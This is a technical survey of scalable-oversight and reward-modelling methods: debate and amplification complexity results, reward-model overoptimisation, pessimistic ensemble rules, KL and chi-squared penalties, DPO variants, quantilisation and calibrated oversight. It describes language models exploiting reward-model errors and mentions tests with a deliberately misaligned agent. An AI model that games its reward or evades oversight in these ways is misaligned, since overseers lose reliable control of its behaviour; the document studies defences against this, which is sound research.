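Commenters on Hubinger's post, *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, argued about how this affects the interpretation of the complexity results. One reasoned that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P. Optimal debate and amplification models would solve such problems (assuming that PSPACE is larger than P). On this view, nobody can build the optimal models, so safety arguments about them do not apply to the models people can build.

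Another commenter replied that P stands for what a human can do. The first step would then mean that nobody can build a machine that solves problems humans cannot, which is much less plausible. The first commenter answered that the proofs require the human to do specific polynomial-time tasks, so P has to mean the complexity class.

The best argument for the literal reading is that a theorem only follows from exact definitions. If "polynomial time" loosely means "easy for a person", the proofs are no longer valid. The literal reading also makes the gap between optimal models and real ones easier to see. Obfuscated arguments are a failure caused by this gap, since debate works only when debaters can find every flaw.

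The best argument for the analogy is that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, not what is feasible at a given size. On this view, the proofs show whether a method can, even in principle, turn a weak judge into a stronger one. The second commenter compared them to proofs that a learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions. Engineers never meet those conditions, but they trust an algorithm more when it has such a proof.

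Hubinger wrote that he had assumed what he needed for the proofs, and that it was reasonable to interpret them as something like an analogy. He agreed that arguments about optimal models do not automatically apply to real ones, and said the answer was to find guarantees that hold for models that are not optimal.

I think the analogy with complexity classes gives some reason to believe that both methods can extend a human's judgement, but little reason to rank amplification above debate. The proof in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* relies on exponentially deep delegation, which no real training run could carry out. The guarantees for doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate can be taken more literally, because they limit the computing power that the honest side needs.

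### Where the two methods still coincide

Both methods depend on arguments that may be enormous but are made of steps a human can understand. Barnes and Christiano note that assuming such an argument exists is roughly equivalent to assuming that a large HCH tree could compute the answer.

This gives a direct way to turn one into the other. If an HCH tree of polynomial depth answers a question correctly, an honest debater can defend each answer in the tree by citing the answers to its subquestions. If the opponent disputes one of those, the debate moves to that subquestion, and it eventually reaches a question a human can answer unaided. In the adding example, the 15 tasks in the tree are also all the claims an honest Alice might have to defend. The conversion works even if human judgement is a black box, as long as the human answers consistently and the debater can work out any part of the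 tree.

An HCH tree gives an honest debater a way to defend a correct claim, but no way to find the flaw in someone else's false claim.

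## What optimisation theory shows about reward-model ensembles

A pessimistic formula connects three seemingly different cautious rules for scoring with an ensemble: taking the average score, taking the lowest score, and taking the average minus a multiple of the variance. Deriving the formula shows what each rule assumes about the reward models' errors.

### Overoptimisation

As a language model trains against a reward model, its scores keep rising, but the quality of its answers often improves for a while and then declines. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on data labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the smaller ones.

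One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed the curve

d(a − bd)

where a and b are fitted constants. It rises at first, peaks at d = a/2b and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for n up to 60,000.

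Random noise alone would not cause the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing high-scoring answers selects for quality and noise equally, so only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality, but quality never declines. Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward models must also make errors of some other kind. An ensemble may help if its members make different errors on unusual answers, because their disagreement is then a warning.

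Combining reward models cannot add preference data, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed. They prove that the average improvement over the starting model is at most

σ√(2 × min(D, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, D is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and no limit on D, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this ceiling by only 38%. The ceiling holds however the developer uses the comparisons. So in this model, an ensemble trained on the same data can help a developer get closer to the ceiling, but it cannot raise it.

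### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained ensembles, usually of five reward models, on the same data. The members differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. They compared the three rules. Below, μ is the mean of the members' scores and σ² is their variance. In the hypothetical example used here, the five members score an answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6.

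| Rule | Combined score | In this example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | μ | 2 |
| Worst member | lowest score | 1 |
| Variance rule | μ − λσ² | 0, with λ = 0.5 |

If the answer deserves a 1, one faulty member can double its score under the mean. The worst-member rule ignores the faulty member. As Coste and colleagues point out, it prevents overestimates as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate. But a single member that underrates a good answer also lowers the ensemble's score for it. The variance rule lowers the score whenever the members disagree, by an amount that depends on the constant λ, which the developer chooses.

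### An adversary who pays to change the odds

Hahami and colleagues start from a probability distribution p over the rewards that an answer might deserve. For an ensemble of k members, p can give each member's score a probability of 1/k. They then imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution Q in order to make the expected reward low. Moving away from p costs the adversary β × KL(Q ‖ p), so the effective reward is the smallest value of

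E_Q[r] + β × KL(Q ‖ p)

where E_Q[r] is the average reward under Q.

To find it, let C = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define

Q*(r) = p(r) × exp(−r/β) / C.

This distribution shifts probability towards low rewards, and C makes the probabilities sum to one. If we take logarithms and solve for r, we get

r = −β log C − β log(Q*(r)/p(r)).

Substituting this into the adversary's total cancels the terms in log p and leaves

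−β log C + β × KL(Q ‖ Q*).

The adversary's best choice is therefore Q*, which makes the second term zero, and the effective reward is

−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This is nearly the same argument that gave the optimal model for the KL-penalised training objective. The difference is that an adversary here shifts probability towards low estimates of one answer's reward, instead of a model shifting it towards answers with high rewards.

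The formula is much older than reward models for chatbots. In finance it is usually called the entropic risk measure, and *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) lists several other names, including tilted empirical risk minimisation.

### Recovering the three rules

When β is large, the adversary can barely move. In that case exp(−r/β) is close to 1 − r/β, so C is close to 1 − μ/β and −β log C is close to μ. The formula therefore approaches the mean as β grows.

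When β is small, the lowest scores dominate C. Suppose m of the k members give the lowest score, r_min. Then the effective reward is approximately

r_min + β log(k/m).

The second term vanishes as β goes to zero, leaving the worst-member rule. For any β, the effective reward lies between r_min and the full expression.

The variance rule comes from assuming a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A standard identity gives

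E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/2β²).

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β yields

μ − σ²/2β

exactly, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions this is only the start of a series. The next term is the average of (r − μ)³ divided by 6β², which measures whether the unusual scores tend to lie above or below the mean.

These results are slightly weaker than the special-case relation defined at the start of this report. Unless all the members agree, no positive value of β makes the formula equal to the mean or the worst-member rule, although it can get as close as we like. The variance rule is exact only for a normal distribution, which a finite list of differing scores never has.

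### Eight members against two

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with an example in which eight of ten reward models score a suspect answer highly and two flag it. If the eight give it 2 and the two give it −1, the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| β | Probability the adversary gives to −1 | Effective reward | Variance rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 25% | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 83% | 0.43 | 0.68 |
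| 0.25 | over 99.9% | −0.60 | −1.48 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the probability of the low score from 20% to 83%. This lowers the expected reward to −0.50 but adds a penalty of 0.93, so the effective reward is 0.43. At β = 0.25, the adversary picks the low score almost every time. The effective reward is still above −1 because the penalty adds about 0.25 × log 5, or 0.40.

The variance rule is too mild at β = 1 and too harsh at β = 0.25. Below β = 0.3 it gives the answer a lower score than any of the ten members does. (The table divides by the number of members to get the variance, as Coste and colleagues do. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less, which would make the last value −1.80.)

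Hahami and colleagues object that no distribution over the members' scores could justify a value below all of them. That's true if the ten scores are the only possible values of the true reward. But if they are a sample from a normal distribution, the true reward could well be lower than any of them, and −1.48 is the right effective reward for a normal distribution with this mean and variance. So choosing between the two columns depends partly on whether the ensemble is treated as a complete list of possibilities or as a sample.

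Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance rule for small ensembles because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from only a few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

### Disagreement above and below the mean

Now suppose eight members score an answer 0.8 and two score it 3.8. The mean and variance are again 1.4 and 1.44, so the variance rule still gives 0.68 at β = 1. But the effective reward is 1.01 instead of 0.43, because the unusual scores are now the high ones and the adversary gains little from them. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) describes this difference for investments, where a variance penalty counts unexpected gains as well as losses, while the robust formula penalises only losses.

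This can make the variance rule rank an answer higher when no ensemble member prefers it. In the earlier example, the five members scored an answer 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and the rule gave it a combined score of 0. If all five score a second answer 1, its combined score is 1, so it ranks above the first answer even though one member strongly prefers the first. The effective reward can never produce such a reversal, because raising one member's score always raises it. At β = 1, it is 1.22 for the first answer and 1 for the second.

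When the members' scores are close together compared with β, the two rules nearly agree whatever the shape of the distribution. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017) describe a more general result in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*. If the adversary's penalty is almost any smooth measure of the difference between Q and p, the effective reward is approximately the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues take the success of the variance rule in practice as a sign that real ensembles are fairly symmetric, with a single peak. I think this is weak evidence, because the rule would also approximate the formula well for an asymmetric ensemble whose members disagree only slightly.

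The variance rule depends on penalising the adversary for deviating. If the adversary can instead deviate without penalty up to a fixed limit, the penalty for disagreement between members is proportional to the standard deviation, as *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) finds for small limits. Doubling the disagreement then doubles the penalty for it, whereas the variance rule would quadruple that penalty.

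### The same formula with the signs reversed

Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic version. They introduce an imaginary event, "success", and assume that an answer with reward r succeeds with probability exp(r/β), after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. If the reward is uncertain, the answer's chance of success is E_p[exp(r/β)]. Starting from the reference model and conditioning on success multiplies each answer's probability by that chance. The result is the optimal model for an effective reward of

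β log E_p[exp(r/β)].

This formula differs from the pessimistic one only in two signs, but it raises an answer's score when the members disagree. In the ensemble of eight against two, it gives 1.79 at β = 1, compared with a mean of 1.4.

Suppose the language model can choose between this disputed answer and a safe one that all ten members score as 1, and the reference model gives both answers the same probability. With β = 1 in the training objective too, the optimal model gives the disputed answer 69% of the time under the optimistic formula, 60% under the mean and 36% under the pessimistic formula. The optimistic and pessimistic formulas therefore lead to opposite preferences, although they look almost identical.

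The three come out in this order because each corresponds to a different mean of the same multipliers. If member i were the only reward model, it would multiply the answer's reference probability by exp(rᵢ/β), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The optimistic formula takes the arithmetic mean of these multipliers, averaging the scores amounts to taking the geometric mean, and the pessimistic formula takes the harmonic mean. Here the means are 5.98, 4.06 and 1.53.

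Hahami and colleagues call the optimistic version Bayesian-optimal when robustness is not a concern, but this depends on the assumed link between reward and success. Someone maximising expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the mean, because an uncertain reward affects that objective only through its average. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) make a related criticism of this style of derivation, which is that the probabilities it produces need not match the probability an agent should assign to an action being best.

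Their example also shows when optimism makes sense. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent doesn't know which. If both are equally likely, the unknown action is worth 0 on average, so an agent that compares averages may never try it. But trying it once reveals which reward it gives. At worst, the agent gets 3 less than the known action would have given in that one round, and at best it gains an extra 1 in every later round. With β = 1, the optimistic formula values the unknown action at 1.33, more than the known action's 1, so the agent tries it. The pessimistic formula values it at −1.33. According to *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020), an exploration algorithm called K-learning relies on this exponential form of optimism.

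A language model that trains against fixed reward models gets no such correction. If it tries an answer that they overrate, the score stays high and training reinforces the mistake. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) makes the choice explicit with a single sign in its training objective. When people keep supplying new comparisons, the method favours reward estimates that imply a high value. For fixed data, the sign is flipped so that the method disfavours those estimates.

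### One coefficient or two

Hahami and colleagues use β to set the strength of two penalties, one on moving the language model away from the reference model and one on the adversary for moving Q away from p. They acknowledge that the two strengths are distinct and need not be equal, and say they use the same value for simplicity. But using the same value also gives them their recommended λ, 1/(2β), without any tuning.

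Experiments by Coste and colleagues suggest that this value can be far too high. Their main reinforcement-learning runs with the variance rule used λ = 0.5 and a KL penalty of 0.01. The tied formula would have set λ to 50, a hundred times as high, whereas a λ of 0.5 corresponds to an adversary with a penalty weight of 1, not 0.01. With λ = 50, the answer that eight of ten members scored 2 would get −70.6. The exact formula avoids such extreme values, but at β = 0.01 its result for an ensemble of five differs from that of the worst-member rule by at most 0.016. The theoretical preprint reports no training runs, so it offers no evidence that the tied value works.

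The link between λ and β is still useful for thinking about scale. Doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be halved to keep the same balance. A developer who copies λ from an experiment whose reward models use a different scale is in effect choosing a different amount of pessimism.

Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues had already combined the two kinds of KL penalty, with a separate coefficient for each, in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016). One penalty limits how far an agent's actions can move from a default, and the other limits how far its beliefs can move from its model of the world. The sign of the second coefficient determines whether the agent is optimistic or pessimistic. Limiting cases include an agent that trusts its model fully and one that plans for the worst case.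 Hahami and colleagues add the application to uncertain rewards in language-model training and the match with the three ensemble rules.

### One adversary for each answer

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) also applies the entropic risk measure to uncertain rewards, and finds that its limits are the mean and the worst case. It applies the measure to a whole policy's value under each possible reward function, whereas Hahami and colleagues apply it to each answer separately. Their adversary can therefore give less weight to one reward model on one answer and to a different reward model on the next.

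Suppose one reward model in an ensemble scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 0, a second scores A at 0 and B at 2, and both score answer C at 0.9. If we take the worst score for each answer, A and B get 0, and C is best. But a policy that gives A and B half the time each earns an average of 1 from either reward model, which beats C. Choosing the worst reward model once for the whole policy, instead of separately for each answer, therefore changes which policy is optimal, even though the formula is the same.

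### What the formula needs from the ensemble

The effective reward is only as good as the distribution p. Suppose 20% of the reward models a developer could train would flag a certain bad answer and the rest would score it 2. In a random ensemble of five, there is a 33% chance that all five models score the answer 2, and every rule for combining their scores then gives 2 as well. Hahami and colleagues note that even when p has the right shape on average, applying the exact formula to a small sample overestimates the effective reward on average.

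They also require calibration, which means the spread of p should match how wrong the reward models are. Standard preference data make this harder, because the label is the same whether an annotator was 51% or 99% sure. They suggest recording the annotator's confidence and training with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

Pessimistic rules also depend on where each reward model puts its zero, which preference data cannot determine. Comparisons give only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to one member's scores for that prompt doesn't change how well it fits the data. Suppose one member scores answers A and B at 3 and 1, and another scores them at 1 and 2. The mean ranks A higher by 0.5, and adding a constant to the second member's scores doesn't change that gap. But if we add 2 to the second member's scores, the worst-member rule ranks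 A higher, by 3 to 1. If we subtract 2 instead, it ranks B higher, by 0 to −1. The variance rule with λ = 0.5 and the exact formula with β = 1 switch in the same way.

Mei and colleagues deal with this ambiguity by requiring the average reward to be zero over prompts and answers from a chosen model. A developer using a pessimistic ensemble would have to do something similar for each prompt. Even then, different choices of answers to average over could produce different optimal models from the same comparisons.

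## Which conservative objectives coincide and which only share the word

The formula for a KL penalty contains no rewards, but we can also write the penalty as a worst case over possible rewards. This makes it easier to compare with pessimistic ensembles, whose rules do contain rewards.

### A KL penalty as a worst case over rewards

Let D be a change that takes an answer's reward from r(y) to r(y) − D(y). For any two distributions p and q over answers, β KL(p ‖ q) is the largest value, over all choices of D, of

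E_p[D] − β log E_q[exp(D/β)].

To see why, define

q_D(y) = q(y) × exp(D(y)/β) / E_q[exp(D/β)].

Taking the logarithm of q_D/q and averaging over p turns the expression above into

β KL(p ‖ q) − β KL(p ‖ q_D).

The second term is zero when q_D = p, which happens when D = β log(p/q), and otherwise it lowers the total.

Now let p be the language model π and q the reference model. The training objective, expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref), becomes the smallest value, over all D, of

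E_π[r − D] + β log E_ref[exp(D/β)].

An imaginary adversary chooses D to lower the model's reward, and the second term is the price it pays. Adding a constant to D changes nothing, because the two terms cancel, so we can choose the constant that makes the price zero. The objective is therefore the lowest expected reward over all the rewards r − D that satisfy

E_ref[exp(D/β)] ≤ 1.

In an earlier example, the reference model gave answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time. A had a reward of 0 and B had a reward of 1, and the optimal model for β = 1 gave B 23% of the time. Against that model, the adversary cuts B's reward from 1 to 0.16 and raises A's from 0 to 0.16. It can cut B's reward this much only if it also raises A's.

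*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) derives this set of rewards for reinforcement learning in general. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a similar result for any convex penalty. It also shows that the optimal model under the penalty is optimal for the worst-case reward with no penalty. This doesn't distinguish that model from others in the example, because the worst-case reward is the same for both answers and so every model is optimal for it.

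*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) studies an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its answers. With N possible answers, the entropy equals log N minus the KL divergence from a uniform distribution. The bonus and the KL penalty therefore have the same optimal model, but the bonus adds β log N to every reward in the adversary's set. As a result, the original reward belongs to the KL set (take D = 0) but not to the entropy set. Brekelmans and colleagues say that replacing entropy with a divergence removes the odd implication that training is not robust to the reward it uses.

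### A test for conservative objectives

A natural test is whether two conservative objectives start from the same estimated reward and guard against the same set of rewards, ignoring any constant added to every reward for a prompt. If they do, they give every model the same worst-case value, up to a constant. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) shows how to derive the penalty from the set. The penalty is the largest E_π[D] that the set allows, where D is the estimated reward minus a reward in the set.

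A test that compares only the optimal models would be too easy to pass. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any collection of rewards, some entropy-regularised problem has a solution that is also optimal in the worst case over that collection. The proof uses log π* as the reward, where π* is a worst-case optimal model, so constructing the reward requires finding π* first.

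KL penalties and ensembles fail the test because their sets depend on different things. Under a KL penalty, the adversary can lower the reward of an answer y by at most β log(1/π_ref(y)), however much it raises the rewards of other answers, so the limit depends only on how often the reference model gives y. Under the worst-member rule, the adversary can use any member's score, so the limit depends only on how much the members disagree. The table compares two hypothetical answers, with β = 1.

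| Answer | Reference probability | Members' scores | Largest cut under the KL penalty | Cut from the mean under the worst-member rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common but disputed | 50% | 2, 2, 2, 2, −3 | 0.7 | 4 |
| Rare but agreed | One in a million | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 13.8 | 0 |

A KL penalty can therefore protect against a mistake that every member of an ensemble makes, if the answer is rare under the reference model. An ensemble can protect against a mistake on a common answer, if at least one member does not make it. Developers can use both, as Coste and colleagues did in some of their runs, but neither protects against a mistake that every member makes on a common answer.

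### DPO and RLHF

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It comes from rearranging the formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

If the probability that people prefer one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in reward, the term with Z(x) cancels and DPO can fit the log-ratios directly to the comparisons. DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) have the same optimum if this model of preferences is right, the comparisons cover every answer, DPO can represent the language model that matches each reward function, and the reinforcement learning runs to its optimum. On finite data they can differ. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C equally often, β = 1, and the comparisons cover only A and B, with a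 fitted gap of 1 in A's favour. A reward model might score C one point above A, in which case RLHF gives C 67% of the time, while DPO might leave C at 33%. Both fit the comparisons equally well, but the two networks generalise differently to C, which nobody compared.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation. Their method, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π/π_ref, χPO uses z + log z. This corresponds to adding a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence

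χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²].

This penalty suits the problem because the reward model learns from the reference model's answers. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on an answer, and suppose its average square over those answers is ε². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[(π/π_ref)|e|] ≤ ε√(1 + 2χ²(π ‖ π_ref)).

The chi-squared divergence therefore limits how much worse the reward model can get as the language model moves away. (Huang and colleagues state this for the error in the difference between two answers' rewards.)

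We can also write the chi-squared penalty as a worst case over rewards. β times the divergence is the largest value, over all D, of

E_π[D] − E_ref[D] − E_ref[D²]/(2β).

The adversary is now penalized in proportion to the average square of its changes. For small changes, this is nearly the same as its penalty under KL, apart from a constant, but for large changes it's far lower. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 20β, and the reference model gives that answer one time in a million. For correcting the error, the adversary is penalized 6.2β under KL and 0.0002β under chi-squared. If all the other answers have equal rewards, the optimal model under a KL penalty gives the overrated answer 99.8% of the time. With χPO's combined penalty and the same β, the optimal model gives it about 18 times in a million. The drawback is that χPO would hold back a rare answer just as firmly if it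 really were that good.

A developer could instead raise β. Huang and colleagues show the trade-off with an example that has four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer, worth ½, half the time. Two other answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. There is a fair chance that neither appears in the data, so the fitted reward may swap their values. The last answer is worth 0 and has the remaining probability.

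Suppose n = 10,000 and the fitted reward is the wrong one. DPO with β = 0.054 gives the worthless rare answer about half the time, while χPO with β = 0.01 gives it about 0.2% of the time. Raising DPO's β to 0.1 cuts its rate to 1.5%, so a larger β mostly solves the problem in this case. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO can do badly at every β.

Huang and colleagues also prove a general guarantee for χPO. For any comparison model π*, C = 1 + 2χ²(π* ‖ π_ref) measures how poorly the data cover π*. With a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of π*'s by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n). The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered model DPO could have chosen. The χPO guarantee assumes that the preference model is correct, that the network can represent the optimal model, and that the rewards implied by the network's probabilities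 are bounded. The best β depends on C and the true rewards, and the researchers say it's unclear how to choose it from data.

χPO's pessimism is implicit because it never trains an adversary. Huang and colleagues prove that the model it produces maximises the penalised objective for the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. DPO+SFT adds a term that keeps the reference model's answers likely, and several papers had proposed it as a form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues show that DPO+SFT lacks this guarantee unless the set of possible models is convex, which they consider unrealistic for language models.

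### Pessimistic reward fine-tuning

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, put the pessimism in the reward model. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and fine-tunes it to minimise

V_r(π_r) − V_r(π_ref) + βL(r).

Here V_r(π) is the average reward that r gives to the answers of a model π, π_r is best-of-n sampling with r as the scorer, and L(r) measures how badly r predicts the human comparisons. The fine-tuning lowers the scores of answers that the current reward model scores highly, as long as the reward model still fits the comparisons. In PET, β sets the weight on fitting the data, so a larger β means less pessimism.

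PET guards against rewards that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. With enough data, any such reward must be close to the true one on average over the reference model's answers. The chi-squared penalty limits its adversary in roughly the same way, but the two sets of rewards differ because PET considers only those its network can represent. A KL penalty's set starts from the fitted reward but otherwise does not depend on how well a reward fits the data.

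Xu and colleagues argue that a pessimistic reward model makes a KL penalty unnecessary. On a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with PET's pessimistic reward model beat human-written summaries 39.2% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the ordinary reward model. Full reinforcement learning without a KL penalty also did well, even though the trained model ended up far from the reference model.

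PET's guarantee covers only best-of-n sampling, which already limits how far a model can move because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. In Huang and colleagues' four-answer example, if the only two rewards available are the right one and the one that mixes up the rare answers, both fit the data equally well, and PET has to pick one. If it picks the wrong one, best-of-4 sampling gives the worthless answer at most 0.02% of the time, while unrestricted optimisation gives it every time.

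### InfoRM's equivalence

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, claim an equivalence with pessimism outright. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a vector h and tries to discard whatever is irrelevant to human preferences. In this space, answers that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues therefore subtract γ times the Mahalanobis distance from the reward:

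√((h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of h over those earlier answers. The distance counts a move for more in directions where the earlier answers varied little. A move of 0.5 adds a distance of 0.5 in a direction with standard deviation 1, but 5 in a direction with standard deviation 0.1.

Miao and colleagues show that this penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning when the reward is a linear function of h. Suppose the adversary can change the reward by dᵀ(h − μ), for any vector d with dᵀΣd ≤ γ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the adversary can lower an answer's reward by at most γ times the answer's Mahalanobis distance. The quantity dᵀΣd is the average squared change over the earlier answers, so the constraint is again a chi-squared limit, restricted to linear changes.

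The match with the chi-squared penalty is still partial, because InfoRM's adversary can choose a different d for each answer. If it had to choose one d for the whole model, only the average position of the model's answers would matter, and outliers on opposite sides of μ would cancel. InfoRM also computes its reward from h with a small neural network, so the equivalence doesn't strictly apply to the system that Miao and colleagues trained.

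The distance penalty differs from a KL penalty because an unusual wording can be rare under the reference model and still have an ordinary h. With Llama2-7B and the same InfoRM reward model, GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with the distance penalty to those from the model trained with a KL penalty by 57% to 13% on helpfulness prompts and 30% to 24% on harmlessness prompts. The rest were ties.

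### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximising a reward. A quantiliser ranks the reference model's answers by reward and samples from the top fraction q:

π_q(y) = π_ref(y)/q for answers in the top fraction, and 0 for the rest.

No answer becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any hidden cost c(y) that is never negative, it follows that

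E_{π_q}[c] ≤ E_ref[c]/q.

With q = 1%, a quantiliser would give the answer overrated by 20β at most once in 10,000 samples, instead of 99.8% of the time. This bound holds however wrong the reward is, but it limits harm only if the reference model is mostly harmless, because a harm found in 5% of the reference model's answers could appear in every answer of a quantiliser with q = 5%.

Quantilisation limits how much more likely any answer can become. This limit is convex, so by Husain and colleagues' theorem it also has an adversary, which can lower rewards by any hidden amount c but incurs a penalty of E_ref[c]/q. The adversary's penalty grows in proportion to c under quantilisation, with the square of c under chi-squared regularisation, and exponentially under KL regularisation. All three methods limit movement away from the reference model, but they guard against different sets of rewards.

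### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), a method for avoiding side effects, has no reference model. It compares each action a in a situation s with a baseline action a₀, such as doing nothing. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could go on to achieve on goal i after taking action a. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, restate it, the agent's reward becomes

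R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the agent could score 10 on each after doing nothing. Breaking a tool would lower the first score to 4, while taking control of a second machine would instead raise it to 16. Both actions change the total by 6 out of 20, so both get a penalty of 0.3λ. AUP penalizes changes in what the agent can do, including gains.

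The designer of an AUP agent, like the designer of an ensemble, worries that R may be wrong. The AUP designer hopes that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true goal too. But the penalty is a fixed amount for each action, so it replaces one reward function with another and doesn't measure uncertainty about R. An action can have a large AUP penalty even if every reward model scores it highly and the reference model takes it very often.

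### Calibrating the amount of caution

Overman and Bayati replace the Qᵢ with scores qᵢ from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models or hand-written checks. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, picks the action that maximises

U(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ|qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the main agent's own score. This looks like an ensemble penalty, but it measures disagreement with the baseline, not among the overseers. If five overseers all score an action 2 points above the baseline, the penalty is 10λ, while a variance penalty would be zero. If the overseers give very different scores but each scores the action and the baseline the same, the penalty is zero, while a variance penalty could be large. An action that every overseer considers safer than the baseline also gets a penalty, so the method relies on a well-chosen baseline.

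Overman and Bayati also adjust λ during use. After each action, they observe a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and set

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where α is the loss rate the developer will accept and η is a step size. With α = 5%, a full loss raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless action lowers it by 0.05η, so λ holds steady when one action in 20 causes a loss. Adding up the updates over T actions gives

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT).

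Once λ is high enough, the agent always takes the baseline action. If that action is safe, λ stops rising, and the average loss exceeds α by at most an amount proportional to 1/T. This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. Violation rates came close to the targets in tests on coding tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent and on text-based games that record ethical violations.

The guarantee covers the average loss, so it doesn't rule out a single catastrophic action. It also requires someone to observe each loss after it happens. Nor does it show whether two penalties are equivalent, because the same update could tune other penalties, provided that a high enough setting makes the agent safe. Two agents tuned to a 5% violation rate would match on that measure by design, even if they took different actions and failed in different situations.

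## What head-to-head experiments show

Head-to-head experiments run two or more methods on the same task and compare the results. They mostly measure behaviour, because they score what a model or a judge does, not the steps a method prescribes. A gap in scores shows that two complete procedures behaved differently on that task, but not which part caused the difference. A tie is harder to interpret, because it can occur when the methods do the same thing, when they earn equal scores in different ways, when neither has any effect, or when the experiment is too small to separate them.

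### Steering methods on AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of making a model bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. It tested them on instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers of each, with 500 concepts per layer. Most methods learned a concept from up to 144 example texts, half of which expressed it.

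The steered model then answered ten everyday instructions per concept. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any zero rating makes the overall score zero. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues chose the strength using half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half.

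| Method | What it does | Average score (0–2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Puts an instruction about the concept before the user's | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains low-rank edits to hidden states | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | Trains all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains low-rank changes to the weights | 0.615 |
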